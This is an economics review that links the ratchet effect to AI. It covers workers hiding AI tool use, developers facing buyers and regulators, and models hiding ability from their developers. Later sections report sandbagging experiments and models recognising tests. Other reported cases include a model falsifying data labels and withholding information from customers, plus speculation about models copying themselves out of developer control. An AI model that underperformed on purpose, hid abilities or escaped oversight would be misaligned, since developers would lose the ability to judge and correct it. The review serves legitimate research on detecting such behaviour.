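Kanemoto and Macleod would expect piece rates to be more common in farm work and sales, where skill is portable, than in manufacturing, where what workers know and the employer doesn't is more often about the job. The actual pattern seems to fit, but it has other explanations. *Job Characteristics and the Form of Compensation*, which draws on four US data sets, found that workers paid by piece rate or commission tend to have more autonomy and fewer tasks than those on hourly pay or a salary. An employer can easily count the orders a salesperson brings in, but if the job also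 included training new staff and handling complaints, paying for orders alone would encourage the salesperson to neglect those tasks. The study concludes that no single model can explain how employers pay people.

Its evidence on tight labor markets, where employers struggle to fill jobs, is a little more relevant. Employers there tend to use bonuses and promotions instead of efficiency wages, which are wages set above the market rate so that workers will fear losing their jobs. This fits the idea that competition for workers makes it safer for them to perform well. It also fits a simpler explanation, that dismissal is a weaker threat when workers can easily find another job.

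Piece rates also exist where the theory suggests they should work badly. Roy's operators hid how easy their jobs were, which greatly reduced output, but their shop paid by the piece anyway. The tree-planting company normally avoids this problem because its manager inspects the ground himself and then keeps to the rate.

Farm tenancies are a better test case because a good farmer can take his skill to another landowner. On the Great Plains, farmers rent land for a fixed cash sum or a share of the crop. A landowner who sees a good harvest might ask for more next time, and the farmer might hold back to prevent it. Allen and Lueck (1999), in *Searching for Ratchet Effects in Agricultural Contracts*, looked for this in data on individual farms. They found limited evidence of a ratchet effect within share contracts, and no evidence that it influenced the choice between share and cash contracts.

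This is roughly what Kanemoto and Macleod would predict, but a weak effect could have other causes. Landowners often know their fields well, so they may have little to learn from a harvest. Weather also makes any one harvest a poor guide to a farmer's skill. Macartney describes Allen and Lueck's evidence as suggestive because it relies on comparisons between farms rather than changes over time. Farms with different contracts may also differ in soil, crops or the people who run them.

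Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2009), in *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality*, found that a growing share of jobs in the United States pay bonuses, commissions or piece rates, which would be puzzling if employers always punished good results. Pay in these jobs reflects differences in workers' productivity more closely than in other jobs, so able workers seem to keep at least part of the reward for what they produce. But able people may also choose employers with a reputation for keeping their promises, and we cannot tell from the figures how much more they would produce if they trusted every employer.

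A direct test would look at what happens when workers gain or lose outside offers for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Courts or legislatures might stop enforcing noncompete agreements, for example, or a second employer might open in a town that had only one. If Kanemoto and Macleod are right, pieceworkers who had been hiding their ability should then produce more, while those who had been hiding how easy their jobs were should produce the same amount as before. The researcher would also need to know whether the new employers could see workers' previous output. If they could, workers might produce more simply to impress them, as in models of career concerns.

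Economists have paid little attention to how employers' market power affects behavior inside the firm. Stratton quotes a 2021 review by Langella and Manning that describes this as a "neglected topic", and a 2026 review that calls for more research on how market power relates to labor discipline. Noncompete agreements would be a natural place to start, since they cover about 46 per cent of high-earning US workers by the estimate he cites. Because so little research exists, the laboratory results of Charness and colleagues remain the clearest evidence that competition between employers can remove the ratchet effect.

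### Productivity gains from AI tools

Employees who use AI tools to finish their work sooner face a choice like the one workers faced in Roy's machine shop. They can hand in more and risk a higher target, or hand in the usual amount and keep the time they save. Job offers from other employers protect them less than they protect a naturally fast worker, because other workers can use the same tools.

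In this invented example, translation agencies pay $40 a document, and an ordinary translator completes five a day and earns $200. A faster translator completes eight and earns $320. If her agency cut her rate to $25, she would earn only $200 a day, but she could move to a rival that pays everyone $40. The rival couldn't pay everyone $25, because its ordinary translators would then earn $125 a day and leave.

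Suppose instead she is an ordinary translator who completes eight documents a day with the help of an AI tool. Once the agency finds out, it can give the tool to everyone and pay $25 a document. Ordinary translators would still earn $200 a day, so they would have no reason to leave. A rival that knows about the tool can do the same, so it would also offer her only $200 a day. If she had kept the tool secret and handed in five documents, she would have earned the same $200 for five hours' work.

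The same distinction explains why Carmichael and Macleod seem to contradict Kanemoto and Macleod. Employers who compete for workers have to let a fast worker keep the benefit of a skill that others lack. But if the worker is fast because of a method that anyone can copy, competition spreads the method and drives down the rate paid for using it.

The translator may still get some protection. Rival agencies will keep paying $40 until they hear about the tool, so she can take her faster method to one of them. Part of her advantage may also be personal skill at using the tool, perhaps because she notices mistakes that her colleagues would miss. If translators are scarce, agencies will have to bid for them, and the rate may not fall as far as $25. That would benefit every translator, including those who had no part in the discovery.

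Employees may hide their use of AI because they think their employer would forbid it or value the work less, or because they expect it to lead to job cuts, so concealment alone would not be evidence of a ratchet effect. A good test would resemble the tree-planting experiment and compare what employees reveal with and without a binding promise about future targets. A company that ordered everyone to double their output would not be testing the ratchet effect, because the new target would not depend on what any employee had shown they could do.

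An agency that wants to learn about such gains could copy the Lancashire lists and agree in advance to share the gains. If it promised to pay $32 a document for two years, a translator who used the tool would earn $256 a day and the agency would save $8 on each document. But if a rival started paying $25 and lowered its prices, the agency might not be able to keep its promise.

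## Which parts of the model carry over to AI systems

The translator who keeps an AI tool secret is still a worker, so the models of competition apply to her without change. They apply less directly when an AI system does the work and the ability that might be hidden is its own. The word "agent" adds confusion because economists use it for the party that works under a contract, while engineers use it for software that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code or making purchases. When a system does worse on a test than it could, the party with a reason to hold back may be the system or the company that built it.

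A developer, a company that trains AI models, sells to buyers and must satisfy regulators. Each model is subject to the developer that trains it. The table compares these relationships on the conditions for a ratchet effect.

| | Developer and buyer | Developer and regulator | Model and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret? | The developer knows its costs and how hard the buyer's work is | The developer knows what its model can do and what safeguards would cost | The model may have abilities that the developer's tests don't bring out |
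| What does effort cost? | Staff time and computing | Testing, safeguards and delay | No fatigue or lost leisure |
| Can the principal rewrite the terms? | Yes in a bespoke contract, rarely under a posted price | Yes, by changing the rules | Yes, and it can also retrain the model |
| What would parting cost? | The buyer has to adapt another system, and the developer loses work it did for this buyer alone | The developer loses the market that the regulator controls | The model cannot leave, and the developer can stop using it but keep a copy |
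| Does ability improve the outside option? | Yes for general capability if capacity is scarce, no for fit with one buyer's data | Hardly, because the duties apply whoever buys | There is no outside option |

### A developer and a buyer

Suppose an insurer pays a developer $100,000 a month to process its claims with an AI system (the figures are invented). Most developers would spend $80,000 a month on staff and computing, but this one spends $50,000. If the insurer finds this out before the contract is renewed, it can offer $70,000 a month instead. A developer that foresees this has a reason to hide its low costs, for instance by introducing improvements slowly or keeping more engineers on the job than it needs.

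Whether other buyers protect the developer depends on why its costs are low. If its system is better at processing claims in general, the developer could do the same work for any insurer at a cost of $50,000 and make a $50,000 profit. It would turn down the offer of $70,000, which would leave it only $20,000. Kanemoto and Macleod had this kind of portable ability in mind.

But the developer's costs may be low only because this insurer's records suit its system. It would then spend $80,000 on any other insurer's claims and keep $20,000, so it would accept $70,000 from this one. Fit with one customer's data therefore resembles the job difficulty that Gibbons studied, and better offers elsewhere don't remove the developer's reason to hide it.

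The protection for general capability is also weaker for developers than for workers, because a developer with spare capacity can serve this insurer and all the others. A tyre builder can work in only one plant at a time, so a better offer is an alternative to his present job. If the developer refuses $70,000, it loses $20,000 a month and gains nothing, however good its system is. Outside buyers protect it only if serving the insurer means turning someone else away, perhaps because computing power or engineers are scarce.

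A posted price, meaning one public price for everyone, can protect a developer with spare capacity. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $100 a month for a system that costs $40 a month per customer to run. One customer discovers the cost and demands a price of $60. In a private negotiation, the developer might agree, since a profit of $20 is better than nothing. With a posted price, it would have to charge everyone $60, and its monthly profit would fall from $60,000 to $20,000, whereas losing the customer would cost it only $60. It can therefore refuse and has little reason to hide its costs from any one customer.

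The posted price works as a commitment even though the developer has promised nothing, because lowering it for one customer means lowering it for all of them, which would cost too much. The commitment fails if one customer is large enough. A customer that bought more than two-thirds of the subscriptions could force the price down to $60, because losing that customer would cost the developer more than the price cut. Private discounts for big customers also weaken the commitment, because they let the developer give in to one customer without lowering the price for the rest.

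A posted price also protects buyers. A developer that sees a customer relying heavily on its system would like to charge that customer more. Customers who foresee this might use the system less than they would like, just as the shoppers in Banchio and Yang's model hold back. If everyone pays the same price, customers can use the system freely without the developer raising their price in response.

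A buyer with many suppliers might gain similar credibility. In the model by Ekmekci and colleagues, the employer keeps its promises because every worker can see when it alters a contract. A government department might be in the same position if it published its terms with dozens of developers. An insurer with confidential contracts would not, because other developers wouldn't know if it cut the price it paid one developer after learning that developer's costs.

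### A developer and a regulator

A regulator may impose stricter duties on systems that can do more harm. Suppose strict duties apply to a new model only if tests show a certain ability, and its developer expects to earn $50 million under light duties and $30 million under strict ones. The developer earns $20 million more if the tests miss the ability. If competition among buyers adds $10 million to its earnings in both cases, that difference is still $20 million. Selling to a different buyer wouldn't avoid the strict duties, because they apply to the model whoever buys it.

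The closest equivalent of a rival employer would be another regulator. A developer could threaten to move to a country with lighter rules, but moving helps little if the stricter country applies its rules to everything sold there. Buyers can still affect whether the developer shows what its model can do, if they see the test results. If a high score persuaded them to pay over $20 million more in total, the developer would do better to show the model's ability, like a worker with career concerns.

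The ratchet effect in the strict sense requires a regulator that responds to good results by changing the rules, for example by lowering the threshold for the next model. If the regulator announces a threshold and never changes it, developers may still hide ability to stay below it, but this is not a ratchet effect. Students likewise stopped at 29 letters when they knew that completing more would halve their pay rate.

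Committing to a threshold would remove the fear that it will change, but not the incentive to stay below it. Commitment is also less attractive here than in a factory, because a tyre company that ignores what it has learned about a fast worker only overpays him, while a regulator that ignored evidence of a dangerous ability would expose the public to the danger.

The regulator could instead apply any new duties to all developers of similar models, whether or not they had disclosed anything. Each developer would then gain less by hiding its own results, because another developer's results could lead to the same duties. But in the envelope experiment, talking beforehand helped groups of students hold back, and a handful of developers who meet regularly might also find it easy to agree on which results to hide.

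### A model and its developer

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the economic model to systems in which one AI model assigns subtasks to others and combines their answers. The supervising model doesn't see everything the others have read, and usually doesn't see the reasoning behind their answers. People can read a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its behavior, but can rarely predict from them what the model will do. Rauba and colleagues conclude that both hidden ability and hidden actions can occur, and suggest remedies from economics such as screening, monitoring and incentive schemes.

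Their main example is a gold miner who finds a lot of gold two times in three if he works hard and one time in three if he shirks. A $100 bonus for a good find makes him work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner dislikes digging and wants the money. An AI system gets no wage and doesn't tire, so the hidden information carries over more easily than the incentives do.

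A model may also lose less than a worker by hiding its ability. An able worker at the food stand gives up 12.5 in the first week to look less able, while a model that gives wrong answers in a test loses no pay. But the model also has no later pay to protect. If hiding protects anything, it would have to be the model's freedom to act once it is in use, or tendencies that the developer would otherwise train away.

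The biggest difference is that a model cannot leave its developer. When a fast tyre builder moves to another plant, his old employer loses his skill. If a rival developer gets a copy of a model's weights, the first developer still has the original and can restrict it as before. What a rival would pay therefore does not limit the first developer's power over the model. The first developer can also change the model's ability or tendencies by retraining it, whereas an employer can change only the terms it offers a worker.

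Recent theory treats AI models accordingly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set incentives for a model whose abilities and aims are unknown. Whoever sets the rules has to make honesty and obedience worthwhile for the model but doesn't have to persuade it to take part. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends this approach to many periods and includes a decision to take part, but sets the outside option at zero. Charness and colleagues criticized labor market models for giving every worker the same outside option, but that assumption seems right for AI models.

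Competition among developers can still affect how they treat their models. A company that is falling behind will be reluctant to shelve its most capable model or spend months restricting it. The model may then keep more freedom, but only while this suits the developer, and there may have been a good reason to restrict it. A model that copied itself to computers outside the developer's control would have a kind of outside option. More capable models might find this easier to do, but nobody would want to rely on it as a remedy.

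Competition among models carries over better. When two workers compete for each food stand, an able worker who hides his ability risks losing the stand to the other. Developers and buyers can likewise replace a model that performs badly, usually without waiting for the replacement to learn the job. This favors models that show useful abilities. But when a developer tests for dangerous abilities, a high score may lead to restrictions, and competition then favors models that score low.

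### What talk of preferences assumes

If we say that a model hides its ability in order to avoid restrictions, we are treating it as having preferences. This assumes that its choices are consistent enough to describe as pursuing a goal. The ratchet effect also requires that what happens after a test affects how the model behaves during the test. A tyre builder meets this condition because he expects to be paid next week.

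Bergemann and colleagues describe several ways to understand a model's preferences. On a literal view, training makes some actions more likely by rewarding them, and the model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On another view, preferences are only a description of behavior. If a model chooses consistently, an economist can describe it as if it were maximizing something, without claiming that it wants anything. Economists have long treated people this way, predicting how someone will bid in an auction without knowing how their brain works.

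Coherence can also be a standard that models may come to meet. A system that would pay to swap A for B, then B for C and then C for A would lose money on every round, so Bergemann and colleagues expect markets to favor systems that avoid this. They cite studies in which language models often made consistent choices, larger models more so than smaller ones. They also note that measured preferences can change with the wording of the prompt. This matters for tests because a model may get different instructions when a developer tests it than when a customer uses it.

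A model could also come to hide an ability without anticipating the effects of its test results. Suppose 100 versions of a model all have a risky skill, but ten happen not to show it in tests. If the developer discards the other 90, the ten that remain all have a skill that the tests miss. Bergemann and colleagues call this an evolutionary channel and distinguish it from strategic awareness, where a model considers how its results will affect its later treatment.

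The two channels call for different remedies. A promise about future treatment can only influence behavior that depends on expectations. If selection causes the behavior instead, the developer has to change which versions it keeps.

### Ability that a model can hide but not fake

In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the designer first announces a rule. The model then makes a report, such as a test score, interview answers or its record during a trial period. Based on this report, the rule sets what the model may do and how the designer will reward it. The model then learns more about the situation and acts. It may have private information about which actions it can carry out, what it can find out and what it is trying to achieve.

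A model can pass for a less able one by failing tests, but it cannot pass tests that are beyond its ability. Bergemann and colleagues compare ability to a set of certificates that the holder can withhold but not forge. They also assume that if model A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

The AI model in this framework cannot show an ability it lacks and cannot leave, which rules out the take-the-money-and-run strategy that Laffont and Tirole's regulator faced. The assumption that a model cannot show an ability it lacks is reasonable for many tests by its developer. It is weaker when developers report their own results, because they can train a model on the test questions and make it look more able than it is.

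Their revelation principle lets the designer consider only rules under which the model reports its ability honestly and then does what the designer recommends. Suppose that under some other rule, an able model does best to score low and then act in a certain way. The designer can instead ask the model to report its ability, and give an able model that reports honestly the same treatment it used to get by scoring low. The model then has no reason to lie, and the outcome is the same. The new rule also has to deter the model from combining a lie with disobedience, for example by claiming to be weak and then taking an action the designer didn't expect from a weak model.

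Under this principle, the designer may still have to give an honest model terms as good as a dishonest one used to get. An AI system that makes purchases for a company can illustrate when the designer can do better. The following figures are invented, but the calculations use the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues. The right amount to spend each day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The system knows the right amount but tends to overspend by a fixed sum, its bias. The company doesn't know the right amount, but it can cap each purchase. It measures its loss by the square of the error in dollars.

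If the company knows the bias, the best cap is $100 minus the bias. With a bias of $40, the best cap is $60. The system then hits the cap whenever the right amount is above $20, and on those days the right amount averages $60.

Now suppose the company is equally likely to have a weaker system, which can make purchases of up to $80, or a stronger one, which can go up to $100. If the weaker system has a bias of $10 and the stronger one a bias of $40, the company would like to let the weaker one spend up to its limit of $80 and cap the stronger one at $60. But the stronger system can get the looser cap by failing every test that involves spending over $80. The table shows the company's average loss under different rules.

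| Rule | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Caps of $80 and $60, if the company could see which system it has | 423 |
| The same cap of about $71 for both | 468 |
| Caps of $80 and $60, with the stronger system passing for the weaker one | 490 |

The company cannot use the first rule, so it does best to set one cap and ignore the test result. Similarly, Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator able to commit does best to promise to ignore what it learns.

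If the weaker system has the larger bias instead, the problem disappears. The company would like to cap the weaker system at $60 and the stronger one at $90. The stronger system gets more freedom by showing its ability, and the weaker one cannot pass a test that requires a purchase of over $80. Both therefore report honestly, and the company does as well as if it could see which system it has. In general, Bergemann and colleagues find that a schedule of caps gets systems to report honestly only if the cap never tightens as the ability they show increases. If only systems of middling ability have a large bias, the best schedule gives some of them the same cap and gives the most able systems a higher one.

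Tests of ability do not help the company tell apart two equally able systems with different biases, since either can imitate the other. Bergemann and colleagues show that in this case a single cap is at least as good as any menu of permissions, as long as the biases are not too large.

The conflict in the first example also depends on the company having only caps to offer. The general framework allows rewards too, and these are powerful when only the stronger system can imitate the other. The stronger system loses about 987 points when its cap falls from $80 to $60, measured by the squared distance from what it would choose itself. A reward of slightly over 987 points for passing the harder test would therefore make honesty worthwhile, and the weaker system could not claim it. At the food stand, by contrast, a large enough bonus also attracted less able workers.

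Bergemann and colleagues point out that increasing a model's reward need not cost money. But what counts as a reward depends on how one understands the model's preferences. During training, a reward changes the weights to make the rewarded behavior more likely. This may produce a model that passes the hard test, but that differs from offering something to a model that is deciding whether to pass.

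### Using models against each other

Bergemann and colleagues also show how competition between models could work without outside offers. Suppose two purchasing systems each make their own purchases, and the company knows that their biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. If one overspends by $10 and the other underspends by $10, the company can infer the size of both biases from the difference between their purchases. It can then tie each system's reward to this difference in a way that offsets its bias. In one version, the errors fall from $10 to $1, and the company can choose a reward formula that makes them even smaller. This works exactly only if the company knows how the biases are related, which it might not in practice.

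The designer can also compare reports. If one model's information helps predict another's, the designer can score each model's report by how well it predicts the other's. A model that misstates its information then predicts less accurately and scores lower. When the number of possible reports is limited, a large enough reward for accuracy can outweigh the gain from lying.

Tian shows that this may fail if a model can distort its report by any amount, however small. The gain from a small lie can be proportional to its size, while the penalty under the usual scoring rule is proportional to the square of its size. In that case, halving the lie halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the gain from a small enough lie exceeds the penalty. If the designer increases the penalty, smaller lies will still benefit the model.

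### If the designer can change the rules later

All these results assume that the designer announces a rule and keeps to it. Bergemann and colleagues state this assumption and leave to future work the case of a designer who revises the rule after seeing what the model has done. Their paper therefore does not analyze the ratchet effect, although its best-known example concerns models that hide their ability.

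Tian comes closer because his model covers many periods. He distinguishes what a system can do from what the designer authorizes it to do, so the designer can reward good behavior with more freedom later. But the designer still commits to the whole plan at the start, so a system's early results can change its later treatment only in ways the plan already sets out.

The purchasing example suggests that a lack of commitment does no harm if the stronger system has the smaller bias, though Bergemann and colleagues do not work this out. In that case, a system that reports honestly already gets the cap the company would choose if it knew everything, so the company has no reason to change the cap afterwards.

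If the stronger system has the larger bias, the company cannot be trusted to keep the cap at $71, because it would want to lower the cap to $60 once a test showed that it had the stronger system. A stronger system that anticipated this would act like the weaker one in the test. The company would then learn nothing about which system it had, so it would set the cap at $71.

The cap and the company's average loss on purchases are therefore the same with and without commitment. Without commitment, however, the company doesn't find out what its system can do. That does no harm in this example, but it would matter to a developer that needed to know a model's abilities in order to prepare safeguards.

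The type of reward the designer promises also matters. An employer is tempted to break a promise of higher pay because keeping it costs money. A developer that loses nothing by giving a reward has no such reason to withhold it once the model has shown its ability. A promise of more freedom is harder to believe, because the developer may later decide that the freedom is dangerous.

The economics blog Knowledge Problem also criticizes the framework, arguing that a rule designed once will not be enough and that somebody must have the authority to revise the rules as conditions change, as the operators of some electricity markets do. This is sensible, but the power to revise rules also causes the ratchet effect. If an operator changes the rules for everyone when demand for electricity grows, no individual user has a reason to hide anything, but users would have a reason if the operator raised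 charges for those who had just shown that they could cope with less.

A developer would also find it hard to make a promise that a model had reason to believe. A new model could learn from its training data how the developer had treated earlier models, but the developer chooses much of that data. The developer could leave out any record of a broken promise, or retrain a model that had learned of one.

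## Tests of whether AI models hide their ability

A developer's promises about how it will treat a model matter only if the model behaves differently when it expects doing well to leave it worse off. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test of ability "sandbagging". If the ratchet effect applies to models, a model should do worse when it learns that a high score will lead to restrictions or retraining, and do its best when a high score has no such consequence.

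In many sandbagging experiments, researchers tell a model to do badly or train it to. These experiments show that a model can hide an ability, but not whether it would choose to do so to avoid a later loss. To test that, researchers have to vary the stated consequences of a high score and leave the choice to the model.

### Warnings about high scores

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that some models scored lower on arithmetic after reading that high scores would lead to the skill being removed. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) used a similar design with three models from 2024. Each model had a folder containing the test questions and a document about the test, and it opened the document every time. In one condition, the document said that a score above 50 per cent would lead to "unlearning", training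 that removes a skill. In the comparison condition, it said that a low score would lead to unlearning.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In each pair, the first figure is from the comparison condition and the second is from the condition with the warning about high scores.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.8, 99.7 | 97.8, 97.8 | 98.2, 93.8 |
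| Word problems | 94.7, 94.5 | 93.2, 93.8 | 96.0, 93.7 |
| Science and maths knowledge | 80.3, 80.8 | 81.8, 78.8 | 73.5, 72.2 |
| Programming | 87.2, 86.6 | 82.9, 87.8 | 86.6, 86.0 |

A model that wanted to keep its skills should have scored 50 per cent or just below, like the students who stopped at 28 or 29 letters to protect their pay rate. No model came close to that score. Eleven of the 12 differences are small enough to be chance. Llama dropped 4.4 points in arithmetic, which is too much to be chance, but it still answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly.

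The warning may have had so little effect because the models had no goal that losing a skill would harm, or because they did not believe the warning. They are also much weaker than current models, which might work out the consequences more reliably.

Chaudhary also had another model rewrite the warning repeatedly to push scores down, and GPT-4o mini's arithmetic accuracy fell to 4 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because the rewriting favored any wording that lowered the score, whether or not it did so by making the model expect a loss.

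### When a model believes the warning

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether belief makes a difference. The researchers prompted Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, to pursue a goal and conceal it while answering ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, each question came with a note saying that the test was a stand-in for dangerous abilities and that testers would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

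The model underperformed on 43 per cent of questions with the note and on none without it. Haroen and colleagues then trained the model on fictional documents that presented the note's claims as fact. After training, it underperformed on 96 per cent of questions with the note and still on none without it.

They also read the model's written reasoning to see whether it believed the note. The table breaks down the model's answers when the note was present.

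| | Before training: did its best | Before training: underperformed | After training: did its best | After training: underperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the note | 2% | 40% | 1% | 95% |
| Doubted the note | 47% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Missed it or was unclear | 8% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Before training, the model underperformed about 95 per cent of the time when it believed the note and 6 per cent when it doubted it. Disbelief may therefore explain why Chaudhary's plain warnings had so little effect, though those models also had no hidden goal to protect.

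Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model believes, and Haroen and colleagues concede that the training may have changed the model's inclinations as well as its beliefs. A bigger limitation is that the model's goal came from the prompt. The experiment shows that a model instructed to protect a goal will hide its ability once it believes that revealing it would have bad consequences, but not that the model has such a goal when nobody supplies one.

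Haroen and colleagues had looked for models that would behave this way without a prompt. They gave 13 downloadable models a chance to avoid a threat, such as being shut down or restricted, by misbehaving. None reliably behaved well only because it suspected that someone was watching. Most either refused to misbehave on grounds of honesty or misbehaved even though they knew it was a test. The scenarios did not measure ability, but the results give no sign that the models were protecting a goal of their own.

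### Models that underperform by training or on instruction

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify which models were sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team spent up to 160 person-hours examining them and classified only one correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

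The testers were better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were hiding them. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, though it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. An employer who suspects a worker of holding back has no comparable method. But Taylor and colleagues directly trained the models to underperform, so they warn that the method may work less well on a model that underperforms to serve an aim of its own.

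Before releasing its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested how the model underperformed when told to. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly without the company's monitors noticing. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence that it can underperform undetected, but doesn't show whether it is inclined to. OpenAI might therefore miss sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, if a model started doing it unprompted.

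As Bergemann and colleagues assumed, a model can hide an ability but cannot show one it lacks. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a tester who sees only a model's behavior therefore cannot prove that the model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates. Changing the stated consequences partly solves this problem, because a model that does better in one condition reveals the ability it hid in the other. The comparison cannot detect an ability that the model hides in both conditions.

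### What developers report about current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic sampled 850 records of the model working on biological, chemical, cyber and AI research tasks. Another AI model checked them for signs of sandbagging or other strange behavior and flagged 18. Anthropic found no sandbagging that would have affected the test results.

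In 16 of the 18 flagged cases, the model had found a way to score more points but rejected it as cheating. A model can therefore score lower than it could for reasons unrelated to hiding its ability, much as some of Mathewson's workers held back to protect slower colleagues.

Anthropic calls this a lightweight audit, and it has no comparison condition. Nobody told the model that high scores would have bad consequences in some runs but not in others, so readers can judge whether it was trying only from the written record. The biological and chemical records also came from an earlier version of the model without safeguards. The audit gives some reassurance about these tests, but it does not test the ratchet effect.

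Apollo Research evaluated GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, which differ from hiding an ability. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. But across all samples, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test 41 per cent of the time, rising to 51 per cent when it could reason for longest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in these tests are weak evidence of the model's real tendencies.

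A model can recognize a test without saying so. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Opus 5 would undermine safety research, the model raised the possibility of a test in about 10 per cent of runs. But when testers showed it pairs of records, one from real use and one an imitation, and asked which was which, it was right 95 per cent of the time. Haroen and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, as support for the claim that models may change their behavior when they suspect a test.

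A model that recognizes it is being tested is likely to appear more honest or obedient than it is. In tests of ability, the effect could depend on whether the model thinks its score has consequences. A model that expects testers to act on its score has a reason to hide its ability, while one that thinks the scenario is invented has no reason to take the stated penalty seriously and may do its best. Finding no sandbagging in an obviously artificial test is therefore weak evidence about a real test whose results will decide what a developer does with the model.

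### Role-play, cues or a learned aim

If a model scores lower after a warning, it may be playing a role, such as a machine in a story that wants to preserve itself. It may have taken the warning as a hint about what the researcher hopes to see. Or training may have given it a goal of its own that a low score helps it achieve.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) favors the second explanation. Researchers trained four models to be more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Three of the four became significantly more likely to recognize that they were being tested, but misbehavior on other tests rose by less than 5 percentage points. The study suggests that some behavior that looks like scheming may be an attempt to please the researcher. The evidence is indirect, because the sycophancy training did not cause the behavior that sycophancy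 is meant to explain.

Chaudhary rejects the idea that the models were just following instructions in the rewritten warnings. As evidence, Chaudhary took 2,419 wrong answers to questions that the same models had answered correctly in the comparison condition, and replaced the reasoning before each wrong answer with the model's reasoning from the comparison condition. The models then answered correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

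This shows that the written reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model reasoned that way. A model that was only following a hint would also reason its way to a wrong answer and recover if someone replaced that reasoning. The reasoning also does not always decide the answer. In one case, GPT-4o mini wrote that it would choose a wrong answer to preserve itself and then gave the right one.

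Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one part of the test at a time.

- The warning could say that a high score would remove the skill from some other, unrelated program. A model that wants to keep its own skills would then have no reason to hold back, but one that reads any such warning as a hint might still do so.
- The researcher could say that they are hoping for a high score and leave the penalty in place. A model that wants to please should then do its best.
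- The prompt could leave out the hidden goal and any description of how a scheming model behaves. This would remove much of the encouragement to play a part.
- The model could learn about the penalty in training, so that the test itself contained no warning to interpret.

Haroen and colleagues ran a test similar to the third suggestion, but it concerned honesty with a customer rather than ability. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. The prompt described the situation but gave the model no goal. After training that made it more likely to believe nobody was watching, the model withheld information from the customer in 33 per cent of runs, up from 9 per cent. The same procedure had no effect on the original GPT OSS 120B, so the behavior seems to depend on Redwood's reward training. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for a model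 that hides its ability.

If models turn out to be responding to hints, the developer can rewrite the test, and promises about later treatment will make no difference.

### Language models in contract games

Other studies have language models play the kind of game that economists use. The payoffs are explicit, so it is clearer what a model has to gain by holding back. However, these games rarely include the features that produce a ratchet effect.

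In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal paid an agent a share of the value of its work on maths problems. The agent privately chose between a smaller and a larger language model and decided how much effort to put in. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds and settled on one close to the theoretical best. The agent had finished its own training before the principal began to learn, so it responded only to the current contract and could not hold back in the hope of a better one.

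*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a contract can commit a buyer to a price. The seller can pay to adapt a good for the buyer, which may then demand a lower price once the money is spent. In an earlier experiment with people, an option contract that the parties could renegotiate encouraged investment, but it did not protect the investment between language models. An option that ruled out renegotiation protected it in every game, as long as the price was above both the seller's cost and the value of the unadapted good, and below the value of the adapted one. At such a price, the buyer would buy only the adapted good, and the seller would recover its cost.

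That result fits the theory about commitment. But the game was played only once, and the payoffs were known, so no player could hide its ability.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies hidden effort rather than hidden ability. The effort of looking up information falls on one model, but the information mainly helps the next model in its team. The contract stays the same throughout. The paper also mentions a game by Kirshner and colleagues that studies hidden effort over several periods.

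*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that contract models for AI usually cover a single exchange or service. It proposes contracts for personal assistants that last for weeks and affect how much memory and reputation an assistant keeps. These contracts could create the conditions for a ratchet effect, because an assistant that carries its record forward has something to gain or lose later. No published experiment appears to have had language models with hidden ability play a repeated contract game both with and without a rival principal.

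### The missing competition experiment

The food-stand game would be a good starting point, because its predictions are exact and can be compared with human results. A language model would play the able worker, and a simple program would play the less able workers. The firms could follow fixed rules at first, so that any change in the worker's behavior came from the market and not from unpredictable firms.

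The table shows what an able worker earns in each of four versions. The last version uses the earlier example in which the secret is whether the stand is on a busy corner, and anyone can earn 10 a week elsewhere.

| Version | Earns by producing 50 in the first week | Earns by producing 100 in the first week | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one week | 22.5 | 35 | 100 |
| One firm, two stages | 92.5 | 69 | 50 |
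| Two firms, two stages, secret is the worker's ability | 92.5 | 105 | 100 |
| Outside offer, two stages, secret is the location | 92.5 | 55 | 50 |

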